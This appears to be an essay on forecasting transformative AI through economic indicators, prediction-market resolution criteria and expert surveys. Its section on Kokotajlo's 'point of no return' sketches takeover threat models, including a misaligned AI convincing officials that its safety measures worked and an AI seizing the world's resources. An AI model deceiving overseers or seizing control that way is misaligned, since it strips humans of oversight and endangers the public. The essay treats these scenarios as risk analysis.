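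The most direct evidence on how markets react to AI goes against the simple theory. Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) studied US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. The Asset reports that long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, typically by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Investors may have lowered their growth expectations or come to think disaster less likely. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Lustig, Kung and Paron doubt that lower growth expectations are the whole explanation.

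Public debt is another reason to be careful, because a government that borrows more usually has to pay more interest, whatever people think about AI. If investors expect AI to increase tax revenue, they may worry less about the debt and accept lower yields. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* lists this as one way AI could lower rates. Fiscal policy can also lower rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite Stephen Miran, then a Federal Reserve governor, who argued in 2025 that tariffs and other recent fiscal changes were putting strong downward pressure on the natural rate of interest, the real rate that keeps the economy in balance.

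AI companies' own borrowing could also raise yields, even if nobody expected explosive growth. A columnist for Reuters (2026) suggested that AI investment, which Goldman Sachs put at $7.6 trillion over five years, was perhaps affecting bond markets more than the oil shock from the war in Iran. A modest rise in real yields therefore has too many possible causes to be a reliable sign of an AI transition. A rise to 7%, with inflation steady and no sudden change in government borrowing, would be much harder to explain without one.

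## Writing and resolving forecasting questions about transformative AI

A real interest rate of 7% might persuade most economists that something unusual was under way, but it would settle a bet only if both sides had agreed beforehand on what 7% meant. Forecasting sites handle this with resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding a question's answer. These rules are hard to write for transformative AI because forecasters disagree about what to measure. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the usual targets because "they are vague or don't capture what we care about", and offers no replacement.

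### One boom, many forecasts

*When will we have transformative AI?* (Aldred and Barnett, 2023) is a question on Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts from volunteers. An older Metaculus question, *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020), is about the first year in which world output will be more than 30% above its previous peak. In February 2026, the median forecast was May 2040 for transformative AI and October 2059 for the rise in output, according to a copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved.

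The 19-year gap suggests that many forecasters expect AI to transform the world well before growth reaches 30%, or without growth ever reaching that rate. But 169 people had answered one question and 114 the other, so part of the gap may come from who chose to answer. The medians also move a lot. Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) recorded a median of June 2037 when 155 people had forecast. When 164 had, the median was February 2044, a shift of almost seven years that came from nine new forecasters and any changes the others made.

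Other forecasts cover the same kind of boom. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* includes a bet by the economist Bryan Caplan that no year before 2043 will pass the 130% mark. Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be* is about the fastest single year of growth this century. Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* is a play-money market on a boom before 2035. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record on short-run questions) and 89 experts spent four months forecasting catastrophes and related events. Hadshar reports their forecasts of a year in which world output exceeds 115% of its earlier peak.

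| Question | Growth in one year | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, first year above 130% | 30% | August 2038 | 25% |
| Metaculus, first year above 130% | 30% | October 2059 | 50% |
| Metaculus, Caplan's bet | 30% | End of 2042 | 16% |
| Metaculus, fastest year of the century | 28.9% | 2100 | 25% |
| Manifold | 30% | End of 2034 | 25% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 15% | 2100 | 2.75% |
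| Tournament, experts | 15% | 2100 | 19% |

These forecasts can't all be right. On one Metaculus question, 30% growth is more likely than not by 2059. On another, 28.9% growth has only a one in four chance by 2100. The superforecasters gave less than a 3% chance to growth half that high.

This is partly because the tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out. It is also partly because nobody has much reason to fix the contradictions, since Metaculus has scheduled the 130% question to resolve in 2201.

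The tournament's organisers also surveyed the participants afterwards, and the answers show how much wording matters. The survey defined transformative AI as any scenario in which world output exceeds 115% of its earlier peak in some year (so a boom unrelated to AI would count). The median superforecaster gave this a 3.8% chance by 2070, but gave growth of that size a 3% chance by 2100 when asked separately, with no mention of AI. For the experts, the figures were 16% and 10%. A later deadline can't make an event less likely, so some respondents must have been reacting to the words "transformative AI" rather than the definition.

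The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or that powers a comparably profound change. Superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, more than three times the chance they gave 15% growth. They doubted 15% growth mostly because they doubted AGI would arrive, but their median forecasts imply that even a world with AGI would probably not see such growth by 2070.

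### What economists doubt

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, including Trammell, distinguish more carefully between doubt about AI progress and doubt about growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

The median respondent in each group expected US growth of about 2.5% a year up to 2030. Respondents also gave probabilities to three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14% chance and gave a 47% chance to a moderate scenario in which AI can do almost any five-day freelance programming job.

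If the rapid scenario occurred, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, with an 80% interval from 1.0% to 7.0%. The AI experts' median was 5.3%, and no group's median was close to 30%.

We would therefore learn almost nothing about what these economists think of AI from a question with a 30% threshold. The median economist gave a one in ten chance to growth above 7% even if AI surpassed people at most tasks. An economist who thought AI was about to do that and one who thought it was a fad would both answer "almost certainly not".

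Economists expected several other measures to move much further than growth:

| Median economist's forecast | Starting value | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults in the labor force | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Labor's share of output | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 40% | 62% |
| AI's share of US electricity | 1% | 8% | 15% |

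Karger and colleagues also broke down the uncertainty about growth in the late 2040s, for economists and AI experts together. About 69% of the variance comes from each person's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario, and another 26% comes from disagreement between people about growth within a scenario. Disagreement about how likely the rapid scenario is accounts for only 0.3%. The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it misses any disagreement over which of those is more likely. Still, most of the disagreement among these experts is about what very capable AI would do to the economy.

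The economists' most common written reason for doubt was that new technologies take decades to spread, as electricity and computers did. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of chips, power and data centers. These are reasons to think output really will grow slowly, and they would hold even if GDP measured output perfectly. Some economists thought GDP could fall because people would stop working, or because of unrest or worse.

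*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, looked at the fifth of respondents who forecast the fastest growth. Some of them argued that US GDP might stop being a relevant indicator in a radically changed world. They wondered whether statisticians would count economic activity in space, or whether the United States would still exist.

The 14% figure may already be out of date, because AI has advanced quickly since the survey closed. In February 2026, a separate panel of economists answered a shorter version and gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey. The two panels' growth forecasts for that scenario were close, which is consistent with economists changing their minds about AI faster than about its effect on growth.

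### The point of no return

A question about growth can also resolve too late. *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argued that people worried about AI should care most about the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. That could come years before growth speeds up.

The argument starts from the premise that advances in AI would cause both faster world economic growth and a takeover by an AI system or a group of people using one, each after some delay. The two events may require different AI abilities and have different delays. Anyone who expects them to coincide has to explain why both the abilities and the delays would match.

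Kokotajlo gives several ways in which control could be lost first:

- New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run is useless for replacing office workers but might be worth it as the secret adviser to a political faction.
- Speeding up the economy means designing products, building factories and displacing established companies, which takes years. Cortés conquered Mexico in two.
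- A misaligned AI system may only need to convince officials that its safety measures worked and that the critics are paranoid. Plenty of important people would already be saying so.
- Governments in a new cold war might keep their best AI to themselves, so that it never reached the market.

Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent for a shift in power that came before faster growth. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and it was fairly clear that their power would shape the following centuries. World output did not begin to grow much faster until around 1850.

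The precedent is suggestive but far from a forecast, and Kokotajlo cautions against relying on it heavily. The argument succeeds in showing that the order is uncertain, and it is not meant to show more.

One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can seize control, so growth should pick up at least a little first. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require AI to take over something like 30% of human tasks, and that by then it could probably do enough to cause a point of no return. Another objection is that large commercial uses should come first, even if growth doesn't. Kokotajlo partly accepts this and suggests the market value of leading AI companies as a better proxy than world output. Events since 2020 fit that suggestion quite well, because spending on AI has more than doubled every year while world growth has stayed near 3%.

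For question writers, the most important argument for using output is that it is concrete and easy to look up. Kokotajlo would rather have an imprecise definition of the right thing than a precise definition of the wrong one. That is sensible for someone deciding what to worry about, but people betting on the answer need a precise definition.

The risk of catastrophe also distorts forecasts. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance of a growth boom, a 20% chance that a disaster leaves nobody to settle the question, and a 60% chance of neither. Their score counts only if the question is resolved, so their best forecast for a boom is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%.

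*Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, from a group of forecasters, favors a question about energy for a related reason. If AI overpowered people and seized the world's resources, GDP might collapse while energy use soared. The question is when energy consumption will first exceed 130% of its level in every earlier year. The 40 people who answered it on Metaculus gave a median of August 2073, even later than the date for output, so they evidently did not expect energy use to give an early warning.

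### Which GDP, and which edition of it

The full rules Manifold publishes for its 30% question require inflation-adjusted output in some year before 2035 to exceed 130% of its highest earlier figure. Measuring from the peak is a good choice because it keeps a rebound from counting as new growth. In the comments, one trader put growth in 2021 at 9%, and another answered that it was only 2.6% measured from the earlier peak.

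Manifold's rules accept figures from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the United Nations or another credible institution. The World Bank's headline figure for world growth converts each country's output at market exchange rates, which gives the United States about 26% of the total, while the IMF's adjusts for differences in local prices, which gives it about 15%. If AI raised US output by 110% in a year and the rest of the world grew 3%, world growth would be about 31% by the World Bank's weights and 19% by the IMF's. One institution's figure is enough under the rules, so the answer would be yes unless the question's author excluded that source as unreliable, which the rules allow.

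The deadline is also ambiguous. Growth in 2034 should count because it happens before 2035. But under the rules, the answer is no if nobody has recorded a boom before 2035, and no institution can publish full-year figures for 2034 until that year is over.

Revisions can change how a question resolves even when it relies on a single source. Suppose the World Bank first puts output at 100 in 2033 and 131 in 2034, then a year later raises the 2033 figure to 102. Growth falls from 31% to 28.4%, so a question asking whether growth exceeded 30% would change from yes to no. Comparing figures from different releases can cause larger errors. If the bank switches from 2015 prices to 2025 prices between releases, and prices rose 35% over that decade, unchanged output of 100 would appear as 135.

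Manifold's *Global GDP growth rate below 2.5% in 2025* avoids most of this by relying on the first IMF *World Economic Outlook* of 2026 for the final 2025 figure. But "first" and "final" can conflict, because the IMF keeps revising its figures. That didn't matter here, since the January estimate a trader posted was 3.3%, but it would have if the figure had been 2.5%.

A question that waits for revised data can still be used to score forecasters, but it resolves too late to serve as a warning. If its rules allow 18 months for revisions and growth continues at 30% a year, the economy will be 48% larger by the time it resolves.

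Statisticians may also change their methods before the deadline. Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound of 4 points for US growth in 2025 suggests how much a new method could matter. A question writer must decide whether a better price index, adopted in 2032, can change the answer from no to yes. Rejecting better data would be odd, but accepting it would require forecasters in 2027 to predict changes in statistical methods as well as in the economy.

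In stranger cases, someone would have to choose whose purchases count. National accounts cover what households and governments buy and what companies invest, but they have no category for things that AI systems might buy for their own purposes. If people's output were 100 and grew 2% a year, while output that machines make for themselves started at 5 and doubled every year, total output would grow 7% in the first year and 44% in the fifth. A human-centred measure of world product, which would leave out the machines' share, would grow 2% throughout. Both versions are valid, but they measure different things, and someone who cares about human welfare would want the human-centred one.

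### Judges and baskets

Judges can handle cases that the rules don't cover. A Manifold question about the first general AI system can be resolved by a demonstration that meets all the criteria, a credible statement from the developers, or a majority vote of a committee of the question's author and two AI experts. The developers have an interest in making such a statement. The author picks the two experts, so the committee is less independent than it looks.

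Forecasters also have to predict what the judges will say, which may differ from what happens. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In the survey afterwards, they gave a 13% chance that AGI would exist by 2070. They probably had different definitions in mind for the two questions, but the gap is still large given that the second deadline is 20 years later.

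Judges' positive verdicts are least reliable when the event is unlikely. Suppose a transition has a 5% chance of happening by the deadline, and a panel recognises a real one 90% of the time but wrongly announces one 5% of the time when none has happened. The panel would correctly announce a transition in 4.5% of cases and wrongly announce one in 4.75%, so more than half of its positive verdicts would be mistakes. Judges do better if numerical tests first rule out most of the ordinary cases.

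Combining several indicators can provide those tests. Suppose there are four, each with a 70% chance of showing a real transition and a 5% chance of a false alarm, all independent of one another. The results depend heavily on how many the rules require:

| Indicators required | Real transitions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99% | 19% |
| Any two | 92% | 1.4% |
| Any three | 65% | 0.05% |
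| All four | 24% | Almost none |

In practice, indicators overlap, as those in the Stanford tracker do. A basket of AI spending, electricity use and investment would be close to a single indicator. A better basket would combine measures that could be wrong for unrelated reasons, such as a survey of workers and a count of deaths.

Forecasting questions should be hard to manipulate. An AI company and its cloud provider can raise each other's revenue by buying from each other, so a question about AI spending should count only spending by customers outside the industry. A regulator could double the number of new drugs approved by relaxing its standards. Anyone who writes a question and keeps the right to interpret it shouldn't be able to bet on it.

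### Which questions are worth asking

Forecasters can also estimate how useful a question is before anyone answers it. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) measures this as value of information, which is how much someone expects the answer to change their mind about a bigger question.

Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 30% chance by 2050 and considers two indicators. World growth above 30% before 2035 has a 5% chance and would raise their forecast to 95%. If it doesn't happen, their forecast falls to about 27%. The average change is 0.05 × 65 + 0.95 × 3.4, or about 6.5 percentage points. AI saving a tenth of working hours by 2030 has a 40% chance and would raise their forecast only to 50%. If it doesn't happen, their forecast falls to about 17%. The average change is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 13.3, or about 16 points. A yes on the hours question is weaker evidence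 than a yes on the growth question, but the hours question changes the forecast more than twice as much on average because its answer is less certain.

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their view of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters said how each result would change their view. Of the questions compared for 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

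A question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, ranked third. It scored 1.68% of the maximum possible value, against 0.14% for a popular question about machines matching human intelligence. This gives some support for tracking money spent on AI. But the scores came from eight people who often judged quickly and were thinking about extinction. Someone interested in an economic transition would need to repeat the exercise with that as the bigger question, and the ranking might well change.

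### A 30% question, rewritten

Here is a version of Manifold's question that keeps its 30% threshold and its period, but can also record a transition that GDP misses.

*Between 2027 and 2034, will the world see a growth boom, an AI transition, both or neither?*

1. A growth boom has happened if world GDP in any year from 2027 to 2034 exceeds 130% of its level in every earlier year. Use the World Bank's series at market exchange rates and constant prices.
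2. Take every figure from the first edition of the bank's *World Development Indicators* published after 1 July 2036, and ignore later revisions.
3. An AI transition has happened if at least two of the following occur between 2027 and 2034, and the judges find that AI was the main cause:
   - AI saves US workers at least 20% of their working hours, in a representative survey of at least 5,000 people.
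   - Customers outside the AI industry spend at least 10% of US GDP on AI in a year, in current dollars.
   - World life expectancy, in United Nations estimates, is at least two years higher than two years earlier and above its previous peak, or at least three years below that peak.
   - The US Food and Drug Administration approves at least 150 new drugs in a year.
4. Before the question opens, the site appoints seven judges who have no financial interest in AI companies. Neither they nor the question's author may bet on it. Five votes decide, and the judges publish their reasons by the end of 2036.
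5. If an institution stops publishing a figure, the judges choose the closest substitute.

The thresholds are far from current values. AI saves workers about 2% of their hours, AI GDP was less than 1% of the US economy in 2025, life expectancy normally rises about 0.6 years over two years, and the United States approves about 50 new drugs a year.

Now take an economy whose GDP never accelerates. AI does most routine office work and develops new medicines, which soon sell for a few dollars. People take much of the time they save as days off, which GDP doesn't count. They spend the money they save on things whose supply hardly grows, as in the string-quartet economy. World GDP grows 3% every year, so by 2034 it is only 27% above its 2026 level. Compare this with an economy in which companies build far too many data centers and little else changes:

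| | Quiet transition | Data center bubble |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest yearly growth in world GDP | 3% | 5% |
| Working hours saved by AI | 30% | 6% |
| AI's share of US GDP | 6% | 11% |
| Best two-year gain in life expectancy | 2.4 years | 0.6 years |
| Most new drugs in a year | 170 | 60 |
| Answer to Manifold's question | No | No |
| Answer to the rewritten question | AI transition only | Neither |

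In the quiet transition, AI's share of spending stays below the threshold because AI's price has collapsed, but the other three tests are met and the judges have a fairly easy decision. In the bubble, only the spending test is met, so the judges never vote.

The new rules can still fail. If AI replaced whole jobs, the people who lost them would drop out of a survey of workers, and those who remained might report saving little time. If the medicines were still in trials in 2034, the result would depend on both the hours test and the spending test passing. No agency yet publishes a regular series for AI spending, so the judges might have to estimate it. A transition in which people lost control without dying or changing how they worked would count as "neither", which is the worry Kokotajlo raised.

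Offering four possible answers would at least show what forecasters doubt. An economist who expects AI to surpass people at most tasks but growth to stay near 3.5% would give Manifold's question a probability close to zero. On the rewritten question, the same economist would put a substantial probability on a transition without a boom, while someone who thinks AI is a fad would put nearly all of theirs on "neither".
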